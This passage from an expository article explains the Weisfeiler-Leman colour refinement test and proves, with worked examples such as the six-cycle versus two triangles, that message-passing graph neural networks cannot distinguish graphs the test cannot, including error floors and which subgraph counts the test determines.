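# The Weisfeiler-Leman test as a limit on what message-passing neural networks can approximate

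## Graphs, message passing and colour refinement

A graph consists of points, called vertices, and edges that each join two vertices. Molecules have this form, with atoms as vertices and bonds as edges, and so do social networks and road maps. A message-passing neural network is a machine-learning model for graphs. It assigns each vertex a list of numbers and updates the lists in rounds, computing each vertex's new list from its old one and those of its neighbours. *Theory of Graph Neural Networks* (Jegelka, 2022) lists predicting molecular properties, drug interactions and traffic among the uses of graph learning.

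Some pairs of different graphs produce the same output in every message-passing neural network, however large the network is and however long it is trained. Colour refinement, an older and much simpler procedure, fails to distinguish exactly the same pairs. It colours the vertices of a graph, then repeatedly recolours each one according to the colours around it until no group of like-coloured vertices splits any further. It is also called the one-dimensional Weisfeiler-Leman test, or 1-WL. Since 2019 theorists have used this equivalence to work out which functions of a graph message-passing networks can approximate. For graphs with a fixed number of vertices, these are exactly the continuous functions that take the same value on any two graphs 1-WL cannot distinguish.

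### Graphs and invariants

The graphs in this theory are usually finite and undirected, with no edge from a vertex to itself and at most one edge between any two vertices. A vertex may carry a label, such as the type of an atom. The letter n stands for the number of vertices and m for the number of edges.

A computer has to store a graph's vertices in some order, but that order is arbitrary. For example, numbering the vertices of the path a–b–c–d from 1 to 4 can give 12 different edge lists, all describing the same path. Two graphs are isomorphic if they differ only in how their vertices are named, meaning that some one-to-one matching of their vertices takes edges to edges, non-edges to non-edges and labels to equal labels.

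A graph invariant is a function of a graph whose value does not change when the vertices are renamed. The number of edges and the number of triangles are graph invariants. For example, the four-vertex path has 3 edges however its vertices are named. The number of neighbours of vertex 1 is not a graph invariant, because it depends on which vertex has that name. A vertex invariant gives each vertex a value that stays with it when the vertices are renamed. The standard example is the degree, or number of neighbours, which is 1, 2, 2, 1 along the path a–b–c–d. The term vertex invariant comes from *The Logic of Graph Neural Networks* (Grohe, 2021), while machine-learning papers usually call such a function equivariant.

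Any vertex invariant yields a graph invariant, the multiset of its values over all vertices. A multiset is a collection in which order does not matter but repetition does. The degrees of the path, for example, give the multiset {1, 1, 2, 2}. An invariant distinguishes two graphs if its values on them differ, in which case the graphs cannot be isomorphic. Graphs that an invariant does not distinguish may still be non-isomorphic. For example, a cycle of six vertices and a graph made of two separate triangles each have six vertices, six edges and the degree multiset {2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2}, but the triangle count distinguishes them, since it is 0 for the cycle and 2 for the triangles.

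A graph invariant is complete if it distinguishes every pair of non-isomorphic graphs. Complete invariants exist but take a lot of computation, so faster invariants that distinguish most such pairs are useful.

### The message-passing network

The network starts by giving each vertex v a vector $h_v^{(0)}$, which encodes the vertex's label, or is the same for all vertices if there are no labels. Each layer then computes new vectors from old ones:

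$$h_v^{(t+1)} = f_t\big(h_v^{(t)},\ \{\!\{\,h_u^{(t)} : u \text{ a neighbour of } v\,\}\!\}\big)$$

The double braces mark a multiset. The function $f_t$ therefore has no information about which neighbour sent which vector, only about which vectors arrived and how often. After T layers a readout turns the vectors of all the vertices into one output for the whole graph:

$$F(G) = R\big(\{\!\{\,h_v^{(T)} : v \text{ a vertex of } G\,\}\!\}\big)$$

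If the task is to predict something about each vertex, such as whether a user in a social network is a bot, the readout acts on each final vector separately.

What does training change? The designer fixes the number of layers, the length of the vectors (the width) and the way of pooling the neighbours' vectors, usually a sum, a mean or a maximum. A typical layer, in the form that Nerem, Black and colleagues (2026), in *The Expressive Power of Random-Feature MPNNs Across Graph Sizes*, use, is

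$$h_v^{(t+1)} = \sigma\big(W_{\text{self}}\,h_v^{(t)} + W_{\text{agg}}\,m_v^{(t)} + b\big),$$

where $m_v^{(t)}$ is the pooled vector of the neighbours and σ is the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers by zero. The learned parts are the two matrices and the vector b, separately for each layer, together with any weights in the readout. Gradient descent adjusts them on examples with known answers. Grohe allows more: $f_t$ is a small neural network in its own right, which takes a vertex's own vector and the sum of its neighbours' vectors as input.

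Because all vertices share the same weights and the pooling ignores order, every feature the network computes is a vertex invariant and every readout is a graph invariant. An ordinary neural network that takes the table of edges as input does not guarantee either property.

A simple message-passing layer adds the neighbours' numbers to each vertex's own number. If every vertex on the path a–b–c–d starts with 1, the values are 2, 3, 3, 2 after one layer and 5, 8, 8, 5 after two. A sum readout then gives 26. The two ends always have equal values because reversing the path swaps them.

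Information travels one edge per layer, so after t layers the vector of v depends only on the part of the graph within t steps of v. No information passes between separate components. Grohe describes a common remedy, the global readout, which feeds the sum of all vertex vectors into every layer.

### Colour refinement, step by step

1-WL does something very similar with colours, which are mere names (numbers will do). To compare two graphs, run it on both at once:

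1. Give every vertex its label as its first colour, or the same colour everywhere if there are no labels.
2. Write down a signature for each vertex: its current colour, together with the multiset of its neighbours' colours.
3. Give each different signature a new colour of its own, using one common dictionary for both graphs.
4. Count the colours. If some colour occurs more often in one graph than in the other, the graphs are not isomorphic, and the test stops.
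5. If neither graph has more colours than in the round before, stop without a verdict. Otherwise go back to step 2.

As a formula, with $c_v^{(t)}$ for the colour of v after t rounds, this is

$$c_v^{(t+1)} = \text{Relabel}\big(c_v^{(t)},\ \{\!\{\,c_u^{(t)} : u \text{ a neighbour of } v\,\}\!\}\big),$$

where Relabel never gives the same colour to two different signatures. A signature includes the vertex's old colour, so two vertices with different colours never become alike again. Classes of like-coloured vertices can split but not merge. Since n vertices form at most n classes, there are at most n − 1 rounds in which anything splits, and Morris, Lipman and colleagues (2023), in *Weisfeiler and Leman go Machine Learning*, cite infinite families of graphs that need all of them.

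Two graphs are 1-WL-equivalent if their colour counts agree after every round. Isomorphic graphs are always 1-WL-equivalent, so the test can prove that two graphs are not isomorphic, but it cannot prove that they are.

On the four-vertex path the colours split at once. All vertices begin with colour 1. The ends then have the signature (1; 1), the colour 1 with one neighbour of colour 1, and the middle vertices have (1; 1, 1). Call the new colours 2 and 3:

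| Round | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 4 |

In the second round the signatures are (2; 3) for the ends and (3; 2, 3) for the middle. They get new names, 4 and 5, but the classes are still {a, d} and {b, c}, so the procedure stops. The classes could not be finer here, because reversing the path swaps a with d and b with c.

On graphs without labels, the first round only reproduces the vertex degrees, but later rounds can add a good deal. Schweitzer (2025), in *An Introduction to the Weisfeiler–Leman Algorithm and Recent Developments*, works through a pair of graphs with ten vertices each. The first has a ring of four vertices. One ring vertex has a leaf attached, and a tail of two vertices connects the opposite ring vertex to a vertex with two leaves. The second graph is built the same way, but with a ring of five and a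 tail of one vertex. Both graphs have three vertices of degree 1, four of degree 2 and three of degree 3, so the first round does not distinguish them, and neither does the second. The third round does, because it gives the vertex with two leaves a different colour in each graph. Its neighbour on the tail has neighbours of degrees 2 and 3 in the first graph, and of degrees 3 and 3 in the second.

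1-WL cannot distinguish the six-cycle from the two triangles. Every vertex begins with colour 1 and has two neighbours of colour 1, so all twelve vertices have the signature (1; 1, 1) and get colour 2. If all vertices share a colour c after some round, each has the signature (c; c, c) in the next, so they share a colour again. Each graph therefore has six vertices of the same colour in every round. Counting triangles would distinguish the graphs, but 1-WL cannot recover that count.

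Jegelka explains the failure with computation trees. The tree for a vertex v has v at the root, its neighbours below it, their neighbours below those, and so on, with a vertex written down again each time a walk returns to it. A walk around the triangle returns to its start after three steps and a walk around the six-cycle after six, but the tree does not show that two of its nodes are copies of one vertex. Both graphs give the same tree, in which every node has two children, and the colour of v after t rounds depends only on this tree to depth t.

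The same argument applies to any two regular graphs (graphs whose vertices all have the same degree) with the same degree and number of vertices. Colour refinement can also fail to distinguish vertices within a single graph. Schweitzer's example is a graph made up of a triangle and a separate 4-cycle. All seven vertices keep the same colour, although no symmetry of the graph maps a vertex of the triangle to a vertex of the 4-cycle.

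Strictly, 1-WL and colour refinement are different algorithms, because 1-WL counts a vertex's non-neighbours of each colour as well as its neighbours. Grohe proves that both distinguish the same pairs of graphs, but they can disagree about single vertices in different graphs. For example, colour refinement gives a vertex of a six-cycle and a vertex of a seven-cycle the same colour in every round. Strict 1-WL separates them after one round, since they have three and four non-neighbours respectively. Morris and colleagues treat the algorithms as equivalent for brevity, and most machine-learning writing does the same, using "1-WL" to mean colour refinement.

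### Where the test comes from, and what it costs

The one-dimensional test takes its name from Weisfeiler and Leman's 1968 paper, *The Reduction of a Graph to Canonical Form*. Its opening section describes the vertex procedure much as above, dividing the vertices into classes by degree, then by the number of neighbours in each class, and so on, for at most n steps. Weisfeiler and Leman present this as a known preliminary, remarking that it resembles two methods published in 1965 in a journal of chemical documentation, and then introduce a refinement that colours pairs of vertices. According to Ponomarenko's *The original paper by Weisfeiler and Leman*, the step from vertices to ordered pairs was the paper's main algorithmic idea, and an expert in chemical databases had brought the problem to Weisfeiler and Leman. Colouring pairs or longer tuples gives stronger tests, which have corresponding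 neural networks.

One of the two methods from 1965, by H. L. Morgan, started by giving each atom of a molecule its degree as a value, then repeatedly replaced every value with the sum of the neighbours' values until the number of different values stopped growing. In modern terms, this update is a message-passing layer with no learnable parameters. Morris and colleagues point out that, unlike 1-WL, it drops the atom's own previous value, ignores atom types, and can give different multisets of neighbour values the same sum.

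Running 1-WL the obvious way takes time proportional to nm. In 1982 Cardon and Crochemore found a method that takes O((n + m) log n) steps. For a graph with a million vertices and ten million edges, leaving constant factors aside, that is a few hundred million steps instead of ten trillion. The method outputs the final colour classes without writing out the colours as nested multisets, which could be enormous. *Tight Lower and Upper Bounds for the Complexity of Canonical Colour Refinement* (2015) gives a matching lower bound for all algorithms that successively refine a partition of the vertices, which included every method known at the time, so a linear-time algorithm is unlikely to come from this approach.

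### The two update rules side by side

The formulas for $h_v^{(t+1)}$ and $c_v^{(t+1)}$ are worth comparing because both use only the current value of $v$ and the multiset of its neighbours' values.

| | 1-WL | Message-passing network |
|---|---|---|
| Value at a vertex | a colour | a vector of real numbers |
| Update | Relabel: fixed, gives different inputs different colours | $f_t$: learned, may give different inputs the same vector |
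| Number of rounds | until the classes stop splitting | the number of layers |
| Comparing whole graphs | colour counts | a learned readout |

The important difference is in the second row, where Relabel keeps every distinction it receives but $f_t$ may lose some. Suppose a network pools by taking the mean and starts with 1 at every vertex of an unlabelled graph. The mean of any number of 1s is 1, so all vertices have the same value after every layer. Such a network cannot separate the ends of the four-vertex path from its two middle vertices, which 1-WL does in one round. With a sum instead of the mean, the values were 2, 3, 3, 2.

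A message-passing network cannot distinguish two graphs that colour refinement cannot. For example, if every vertex starts with the number 1 and each layer adds a vertex's number to those of its neighbours, then every vertex of the six-cycle and of the two triangles has 3 after one layer and 9 after two, so a sum readout returns 54 for both graphs. No choice of $f_t$ would separate them, because a function returns equal outputs on equal inputs. Induction over the layers extends this argument to all such pairs of graphs.

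### Two meanings of "uniform"

The theorems that relate networks to 1-WL use the word "uniform" in two unrelated senses, and mixing them up causes much confusion.

In approximation theory, "uniform" refers to the error. A network F approximates a target T uniformly on a set of graphs, to within ε, if |F(G) − T(G)| ≤ ε for every graph G in the set. A small average error is not enough.

In the other sense, "uniform" refers to the network. Nerem and colleagues distinguish two kinds of result, for networks with random inputs whose expected output takes the place of F. In a fixed-size result, there can be a different network $F_N$ for each number of vertices N, with worst-case error at most ε over graphs of that size. In a size-uniform result, a single network with one set of weights must have error at most ε on graphs of every size.

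Let T(G) be 1 if G has an odd number of edges and 0 if it has an even number. 1-WL determines T, since the colours after one round fix the degrees, and the degrees add up to twice the number of edges. A network that computes T is easy to build for graphs with four vertices. One layer computes the degrees, the readout adds them, and a small ReLU network maps the seven possible totals 0, 2, 4, …, 12 to 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0. For 100 vertices there are 4,951 possible totals, and the same construction works with a much larger ReLU network after the readout.

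No single network of this type works for graphs of all sizes. In the graph made of k separate edges, all 2k vertices have the same final vector h, whatever the layers do, and h does not depend on k. The readout receives 2k·h, which moves along a straight line as k grows. A ReLU network has only finitely many bends, so from some k onwards the output is a straight-line function of k. The target keeps switching between 0 and 1, so the output must be off by at least 1/2 for some k.

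The exact theorems about 1-WL and approximation are uniform in the first sense and of fixed size in the second. Grohe notes that when networks are shown to separate whatever 1-WL separates, the network depends on the size of the input graphs. The converse, that no network separates more than 1-WL, holds for every graph size. Luo and Virtema (2026) make the same point in *Unifying approach to uniform expressivity of graph neural networks*, and Morris, Frasca and colleagues (2024) observe in *Future Directions in the Theory of Graph Machine Learning* that most results on what graph networks can express depend on the graph size.

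The word "uniform" has two meanings here. Logicians use it to mean size-uniform. In *Is uniform expressivity too restrictive?*, Khalife and Tonelli-Cueto (2024) use it for networks whose parameters do not depend on the size of the input, and in *Logical Characterizations of GNNs with Mean Aggregation* (2025) "non-uniform" means that a network class and a logic need only agree for each n separately. The same theorem can therefore be both a uniform approximation result and a non-uniform expressivity result. Readers may take the sentence "message-passing networks are as powerful as 1-WL" to mean that a network trained on small graphs will also work on large ones, which is false for the parity of the number of edges.

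## Why a message-passing network cannot go beyond 1-WL

If two vertices have the same 1-WL colour after t rounds, every message-passing network gives them the same vector after t layers, whatever its weights, width or activation function. This holds even if the vertices lie in different graphs. Xu, Hu and colleagues proved this by induction on the layers in *How Powerful Are Graph Neural Networks?* (2018), and Morris and others proved the same bound in a separate 2019 paper.

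### The induction

Run a network and 1-WL side by side on one graph, or on two graphs with a common dictionary of colours. The claim, for every t and all vertices u and v, is

$$c_u^{(t)} = c_v^{(t)} \;\Rightarrow\; h_u^{(t)} = h_v^{(t)}.$$

At t = 0 the colour of a vertex is its label, and its vector encodes that label, so vertices with equal colours have equal vectors.

Now suppose the claim holds after t rounds, and u and v have the same colour after round t + 1. Relabel never gives one colour to two different signatures, so u and v had the same signature, meaning the same colour after round t and the same multiset of neighbour colours. We can therefore pair the neighbours of u one-to-one with the neighbours of v so that each pair shares a colour. By the claim for t, u and v have equal vectors, and so do the two neighbours in each pair. The layer then applies $f_t$ to the same input for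 u and v, so their new vectors are equal.

In other words, for every network and every t there is a function $\varphi_t$ with $h_v^{(t)} = \varphi_t(c_v^{(t)})$. On the four-vertex path, with layers that add a vertex's number to those of its neighbours, $\varphi_1$ sends colour 2 to the number 2 and colour 3 to the number 3, while $\varphi_2$ sends colour 4 to 5 and colour 5 to 8. Training changes the values of $\varphi_t$. The function can give different colours the same value, as it does when the layers average and leave a 1 at every vertex, but it cannot give vertices of the same colour different values.

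If G and H are 1-WL-equivalent, their colour counts agree after round T, so their vertices can be paired one-to-one by colour. Paired vertices have equal vectors, so the readout R receives the same multiset from both graphs, and F(G) = F(H).

The argument works for any functions $f_t$ and R, continuous or not, so larger networks inside the layers do not help. Extra layers do not help either, because 1-WL-equivalent graphs have equal colour counts after every round. *Graph Learning Should Move Beyond Restrictive Views of Spectral and Message-Passing GNNs* (2026) calls a class of networks "not more expressive" than a test if every network in the class gives equal outputs on any two graphs that the test does not distinguish. The induction proves that message-passing networks are not more expressive than 1-WL in this sense.

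Attention and global readouts do not help a message-passing network distinguish 1-WL-equivalent graphs. Attention networks compute the weight on each neighbour's message from the vectors at the two ends of the edge, and those vectors depend only on colours. This meets the condition for the 1-WL limit in Navuluru, Das and colleagues (2026), *Unifying Graph Neural Networks Through a Common Layer Equation*, which requires that edge weights depend on nothing finer than the 1-WL colours. A global readout adds the same sum in any two 1-WL-equivalent graphs.

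Dividing messages by vertex degrees can let a network separate vertices one round earlier than 1-WL. Take the path a–b–c–d–e with a 1 at every vertex, and let a layer divide the message from u to v by $\sqrt{\deg u \cdot \deg v}$. Vertex b receives 1/√2 + 1/2, about 1.21, and vertex c receives 1/2 + 1/2 = 1. One layer therefore separates b from c, while 1-WL needs two rounds because both have degree 2. Jegelka notes that such networks match 1-WL with one additional round, so the pairs of graphs they can never distinguish remain the same.

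Edge labels, such as bond types, require a small change to the test. Chen, Villar and colleagues (2020) prove the bound for this case in *Can Graph Neural Networks Count Substructures?* using oblivious 2-WL. This test colours ordered pairs of vertices and has exactly the same power as 1-WL on graphs without edge labels.

### A floor under the error

The equality F(G) = F(H) gives a number. Let a target function have the value a on G and b on a 1-WL-equivalent graph H. Any network returns one value y for both, and

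$$|a-b| \;\le\; |a-y| + |y-b|,$$

so at least one of the two errors is |a − b|/2 or more. The best possible y is the midpoint. For a larger family of mutually 1-WL-equivalent graphs, the floor is half the gap between the largest and the smallest target value in the family. Networks can come as close to this floor as desired on graphs of a fixed size, which takes a separate proof.

The floor is easy to compute for the six-cycle and the two triangles. A matching (last row) is a set of edges no two of which share a vertex. The six-cycle has a matching with three edges (every other edge), but the two triangles allow only two, one in each triangle.

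| Target | Six-cycle | Two triangles | Best single output | Error on at least one graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of triangles | 0 | 2 | 1 | at least 1 |
| Connected (1) or not (0) | 1 | 0 | 1/2 | at least 1/2 |
| Size of the largest matching | 3 | 2 | 2½ | at least 1/2 |

An error of 1/2 on a yes-or-no question is no better than guessing. If outputs above some threshold count as "yes", the network gives the same answer for both graphs and is wrong about one of them.

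The lower bound on the error can be much higher for larger graphs. A single ring of 600 vertices and a graph made of 200 separate triangles are 1-WL-equivalent, because every vertex in both has two neighbours. The ring contains no triangles and the other graph contains 200, so a message-passing network that counts triangles must be off by at least 100 on at least one of them. More training data cannot reduce this error, since the bound holds for every setting of the weights. The bound does require both graphs to be among the inputs, and it is zero on a collection that contains only one graph from each family of 1-WL-equivalent graphs.

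A function of a graph has a floor of zero exactly when 1-WL determines it. There are three quite different ways to describe these functions.

### Unfolding trees

Jegelka's computation trees, used earlier to explain why the two example graphs look alike, are also called unfolding trees. D'Inverno, Bianchini and colleagues (2021) prove in *A New Perspective on the Approximation Capability of GNNs* that two vertices end up with the same colour exactly when their unfolding trees are the same.

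On the four-vertex path a–b–c–d, the depth-2 tree of the endpoint a has a root with one child, b, which has two children, a again and c. The tree of b has a root with two children, a and c, which have one child and two children respectively. These two trees correspond to colours 4 and 5 in the second round. Vertex d has the same tree shape as a, and c has the same tree shape as b.

Krebs and Verbitsky (2014), in *Universal covers, color refinement, and two-variable counting logic*, work with the universal cover, a version that leaves out any step that goes straight back along the edge just used. A triangle and a six-cycle have the same universal cover, a path that is infinite in both directions.

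The six-cycle also covers the triangle. If the vertices are numbered in order, 1 to 6 on the six-cycle and 1 to 3 on the triangle, the map sends 1 and 4 to 1, 2 and 5 to 2, and 3 and 6 to 3. It maps the two neighbours of each vertex to the two neighbours of that vertex's image. A map with this property, called a covering map, preserves colours in every round.

Coverings give a simple way to construct pairs of graphs that no message-passing network can distinguish. Take two copies of a graph, delete the same edge uv from both, and join u in each copy to v in the other. The resulting graph covers the original, so it has the same colour counts as the two separate copies. For example, applying this to two triangles produces a six-cycle.

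The idea predates its use for neural networks. Krebs and Verbitsky recount that Dana Angluin, in work from 1980, applied it to networks of identical, anonymous processors that exchange messages with their neighbours. These processors may have unlimited computing power, just as $f_t$ may be any function, but no program can distinguish a network from one that covers it. The processors also cannot elect a leader unless some processor has an unfolding tree different from all the others.

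### Counting homomorphisms from trees

A homomorphism from a graph F to a graph G maps each vertex of F to a vertex of G so that adjacent vertices map to adjacent vertices. It may map different vertices of F to the same vertex of G. For instance, the homomorphisms from a path with k edges to G are the walks with k steps in G, including walks that double back.

Two graphs are 1-WL-equivalent exactly when every tree has the same number of homomorphisms to both. *Weisfeiler-Leman Indistinguishability of Graphons* (2021) credits this result to Dvořák. *Lovász Meets Weisfeiler and Leman* (Dell, Grohe and Rattan, 2018) gives a proof that connects it with linear equations.

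One direction follows from the induction above, because a message-passing computation can count homomorphisms from a tree. Give the tree T a root, and let $\hom_v(T)$ be the number of homomorphisms that send the root to v. If the subtrees below the root are $T_1, \dots, T_r$, then

$$\hom_v(T) = \prod_{i=1}^{r}\ \sum_{u \text{ a neighbour of } v} \hom_u(T_i).$$

A message-passing network can count the homomorphisms from a tree to a graph, because each vertex sums over its neighbours and multiplies the sums, which a layer can do. The counts at a vertex therefore depend only on its 1-WL colour, and their total over all vertices is the same for 1-WL-equivalent graphs. Dell and colleagues prove the converse, that graphs with the same tree homomorphism counts are 1-WL-equivalent, by expressing the colours in terms of these counts.

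For example, if the tree is the path with two edges, rooted at its middle vertex, then $\hom_v$ is the square of the degree of v. Summing over the vertices gives 1 + 4 + 4 + 1 = 10 for the four-vertex path and 9 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 12 for the star with three leaves. These totals distinguish the two graphs, even though both have four vertices and three edges.

Every tree has the same number of homomorphisms to the six-cycle as to the two triangles. The root can map to any of six vertices, and each further vertex has two choices, so a tree with k vertices has $6 \cdot 2^{k-1}$ homomorphisms to either graph. A triangle, which is not a tree, has 12 homomorphisms to the two triangles and none to the six-cycle.

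Dell and colleagues show that for graphs with n vertices, trees of height up to n − 1 are enough to distinguish the same graphs as 1-WL. Paths are not enough, and they give two graphs that 1-WL distinguishes even though both have the same number of walks of every length. A network that only adds up neighbours' numbers and then sums over all vertices at the end counts walks, so it cannot distinguish those two graphs.

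### Fractional isomorphism

Write A and B for the adjacency matrices of G and H, with a 1 wherever two vertices share an edge and a 0 elsewhere. An isomorphism is a matrix X of zeros and ones, with a single 1 in each row and column, that satisfies AX = XB. Now keep the equation but allow fractions:

$$AX = XB, \qquad \text{every row and column of } X \text{ sums to } 1, \qquad X \ge 0.$$

A solution is called a fractional isomorphism, and its entry $X_{vw}$ can be read as the share of vertex $v$ that is mapped to vertex $w$. Tinhofer proved in the 1980s and early 1990s that such a solution exists exactly when colour refinement does not distinguish the graphs.

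For the six-cycle and the two triangles, set all 36 entries of X to 1/6. Every vertex has two neighbours in either graph, so every entry of AX and of XB is 2/6. In general, X spreads each vertex evenly over the vertices of the other graph that share its final colour. Dell and colleagues also show that without the condition X ≥ 0, the remaining equations have a solution exactly when the two graphs have the same number of walks of every length. Adding the condition therefore strengthens the test from counting paths to counting trees.

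Fractional isomorphism makes some invariants easy to check. A dominating set is a set of vertices such that every other vertex has a neighbour in it. In the fractional version each vertex gets a weight z ≥ 0, its own weight and its neighbours' weights must add up to at least 1, and the total should be as small as possible. Suppose z is a valid weighting of H, so z + Bz ≥ 1 at every vertex. Then Xz is a valid weighting of G, because

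$$Xz + AXz = X(z + Bz) \ge 1,$$

and its total is the same, since the columns of X sum to 1. The same argument works from G to H, so the two minimum totals are equal. 1-WL therefore determines the fractional domination number.

Arvind, Fuhlbrück and colleagues (2019), in *On the Weisfeiler-Leman Dimension of Fractional Packing*, prove the same for the fractional matching number. Here the weights are on the edges, and the number is the largest possible total when the weights at each vertex add up to at most 1. A weight of 1/2 on every edge gives a total of 3 for both the six-cycle and the two triangles.

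This limits how badly 1-WL can fail on ordinary matchings. The largest matching ν never exceeds the fractional number $\nu_f$, and an inequality of Lovász gives $\nu_f \le \tfrac32 \nu$. For 1-WL-equivalent graphs G and H,

$$\nu(G) \le \nu_f(G) = \nu_f(H) \le \tfrac32\,\nu(H).$$

The largest matching has 300 edges in the ring of 600 vertices and 200 edges in the 200 triangles, so the factor 3/2 does occur. On bipartite graphs, whose vertices fall into two groups with all edges running between the groups, ν equals $\nu_f$, so two 1-WL-equivalent bipartite graphs have largest matchings of the same size. For ordinary dominating sets, by contrast, Arvind and colleagues construct 1-WL-equivalent graphs with n vertices whose smallest dominating sets differ in size by a factor that grows like log n.

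### Which subgraphs 1-WL can count

1-WL determines the number of homomorphisms from any tree to a graph, but it does not always determine the number of copies of that tree in the graph, because a homomorphism can map several of the tree's vertices to the same vertex and a copy cannot.

The four-vertex path shows the difference between counting homomorphisms and counting subgraphs. It has 6·2·2·2 = 48 homomorphisms to the six-cycle and 48 to the two triangles. In each graph, 36 of them turn straight back at some step and 12 do not. In the six-cycle, these 12 trace each of its 6 four-vertex paths once in each direction. In the triangles, they return to their starting vertex, so the triangles contain no four-vertex paths. A message-passing network gives both graphs the same output, so its count of these paths must be off by at least 3 on one of them.

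More generally, the number of copies of a pattern is a combination of homomorphism counts from the pattern and from every graph formed by merging some of its vertices. Merging the ends of a four-vertex path gives a triangle, and 1-WL does not determine the homomorphism count of a triangle. Merging leaves of a star only gives a smaller star, which is still a tree.

Arvind, Fuhlbrück and colleagues (2018), in *On Weisfeiler-Leman Invariance*, worked out the complete list for unlabelled graphs. Apart from isolated vertices, which one can always add to a pattern, 1-WL fixes the number of copies of stars and of two disjoint edges, and of nothing else. The counts follow directly from the degrees. A star with s leaves occurs

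$$\sum_v \binom{\deg v}{s}$$

times, where for s = 1 (a single edge) one halves the sum. Two edges either share a vertex or are disjoint, so with e edges the number of disjoint pairs is $\binom{e}{2}$ minus the number of two-leaf stars. For both of our example graphs that is 15 − 6 = 9.

Surprisingly, every subgraph count that 1-WL determines depends only on the vertex degrees, even though 1-WL distinguishes many graphs with the same degrees, such as Schweitzer's pair with ten vertices.

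1-WL can detect the presence of slightly more patterns than it can count. Arvind and colleagues add three forests to the list: a three-vertex path with one separate edge, the same path with two separate edges, and two separate three-vertex paths. The six-cycle contains 12 copies of the first forest and the two triangles contain 18, but both contain at least one, consistent with the theorem. No pattern with a cycle or a four-vertex path is on the list.

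Chen and colleagues asked the same question about neural networks and labeled graphs. They define a class of networks as able to count a pattern if, for any two graphs that contain the pattern a different number of times, some network in the class gives the two graphs different outputs. Message-passing networks can count stars in this sense, even when vertices and edges have labels.

An induced copy of a pattern has no extra edges between its vertices. Chen and colleagues prove that message-passing networks cannot count induced copies of any connected pattern with three or more vertices. For each such pattern, they construct two graphs that these networks cannot distinguish, one with no induced copy and the other with two. Any such network therefore gives the same count for both graphs and is off by at least 1 on one of them.

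This also holds for stars, such as the three-vertex path. The six-cycle and the pair of triangles both contain 6 such paths, but in a triangle the ends of the path are neighbours, so the induced counts are 6 and 0. The exception for stars applies to ordinary counts, not to induced counts as stated in Jegelka's survey.

| Graph invariant | Six-cycle | Two triangles | Does 1-WL fix it on all graphs? |
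|---|---|---|---|
| Three-vertex paths | 6 | 6 | yes |
| Pairs of disjoint edges | 9 | 9 | yes |
| Fractional matching number | 3 | 3 | yes |
| Largest eigenvalue of the adjacency matrix | 2 | 2 | yes |
| All eigenvalues of the adjacency matrix | 2, 1, 1, −1, −1, −2 | 2, 2, −1, −1, −1, −1 | no |
| Induced three-vertex paths | 6 | 0 | no |
| Four-vertex paths | 6 | 0 | no |
| Three-vertex path plus a separate edge | 12 | 18 | no |

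### Cycles, distances and cliques

Garg, Jegelka and Jaakkola (2020), in *Generalization and Representational Limits of Graph Neural Networks*, list seven properties that message-passing networks cannot decide. Four concern cycles: the length of the shortest cycle, the length of the longest, the total number of cycles, and whether two cycles share an edge. Two concern distance: the diameter, which is the largest distance between any two vertices, and the radius, which is the smallest r for which some vertex has all others within r steps. The last is whether the graph contains a k-clique, a set of k vertices that are all neighbours of one another, for k ≥ 3.

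Garg and colleagues compare two copies of a small graph with a single graph of twice the size. The same problem occurs with connected graphs, such as those of the molecules decalin and bicyclopentyl, which both have the formula C₁₀H₁₈. Decalin's carbon atoms form two rings of six that share an edge, while bicyclopentyl's form two rings of five joined by a bond.

In both molecules, two carbons have three carbon neighbours each, and these two are bonded to each other. Four more carbons are each bonded to one of these two, and the remaining four are one bond further out and bonded to each other in pairs. The colour classes therefore have sizes 2, 4 and 4 in both molecules and connect in the same way, and they still match when the hydrogen atoms are included. Every message-passing network that uses only atoms and bonds therefore gives both molecules the same output.

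| Property of the carbon skeleton | Decalin | Bicyclopentyl | Error floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest cycle | 6 | 5 | 1/2 |
| Longest cycle | 10 | 5 | 2½ |
| Number of cycles | 3 | 2 | 1/2 |
| Two cycles share an edge (1) or not (0) | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |

Those two graphs both have diameter 5, so a different pair is needed to show that 1-WL can miss a difference in distances. One is the cube, with 8 vertices and 12 edges, and the other is a ring of eight vertices with an extra edge between each vertex and the one opposite. Every vertex in both graphs has three neighbours, so 1-WL gives them all the same colour. However, the cube has diameter 3 and radius 3, while the other graph has diameter 2 and radius 2.

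For cliques, Arvind and colleagues' 2018 paper contains a general construction that rules out every pattern with a cycle. It compares copies of a complete graph, in which all vertices are neighbours, with copies of a graph of the same degree that has only long cycles. A small example is enough for the 4-clique. Three separate 4-cliques have 12 vertices of degree 3, as do two copies of the graph that joins each of three vertices to each of three others. The latter graph contains no triangle, and so no 4-clique.

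### Predictions for single vertices

Many tasks require a value at each vertex, and the bound is tighter for these than for tasks on whole graphs. Without a global readout, the output at a vertex depends only on its colour. A vertex of a single triangle and a vertex of a six-cycle have the same colour in every round, so they get the same output. If the target is 1 for vertices that lie on a triangle and 0 for the rest, the error is at least 1/2 on one of the two vertices. If the target is the number of vertices in the graph, which is 3 for the triangle and 6 for the six-cycle, the error is at least 3/2 on one of them.

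Yet a network with a sum readout distinguishes these two graphs as wholes, because it adds three equal vectors for one and six for the other. For this reason, *Which Algorithms Can Graph Neural Networks Learn?* (2026) uses one equivalence relation on graphs and another on pairs of a graph and a vertex.

Feeding the global sum back into the layers lets a vertex's output also depend on the graph's size, which separates a vertex of the single triangle from one of the six-cycle. It does not separate a vertex of two triangles from one of the six-cycle, because the sums are equal. It also does not help distinguish vertices within a single graph, because every vertex receives the same sum. For example, all seven vertices in Schweitzer's triangle with a separate 4-cycle still get the same output.

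1-WL can need more rounds to separate two vertices in different graphs than to separate the graphs themselves. If it distinguishes two graphs with n vertices each, it does so within n rounds. But Krebs and Verbitsky construct pairs of n-vertex graphs in which two vertices, one from each graph, have unfolding trees that agree for at least about 2n − 16√n levels. With n = 10,000 that is about 18,400 levels, so a network with 18,000 layers gives the two vertices the same output although 1-WL eventually separates them. These are extreme cases, and on random graphs the colours almost always stop splitting after two rounds, according to *The Iteration Number of Colour Refinement* (2020).

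### What the proof assumes

The case t = 0 holds only if the initial vectors carry no more information than the initial colours. There are three common ways to break this condition.

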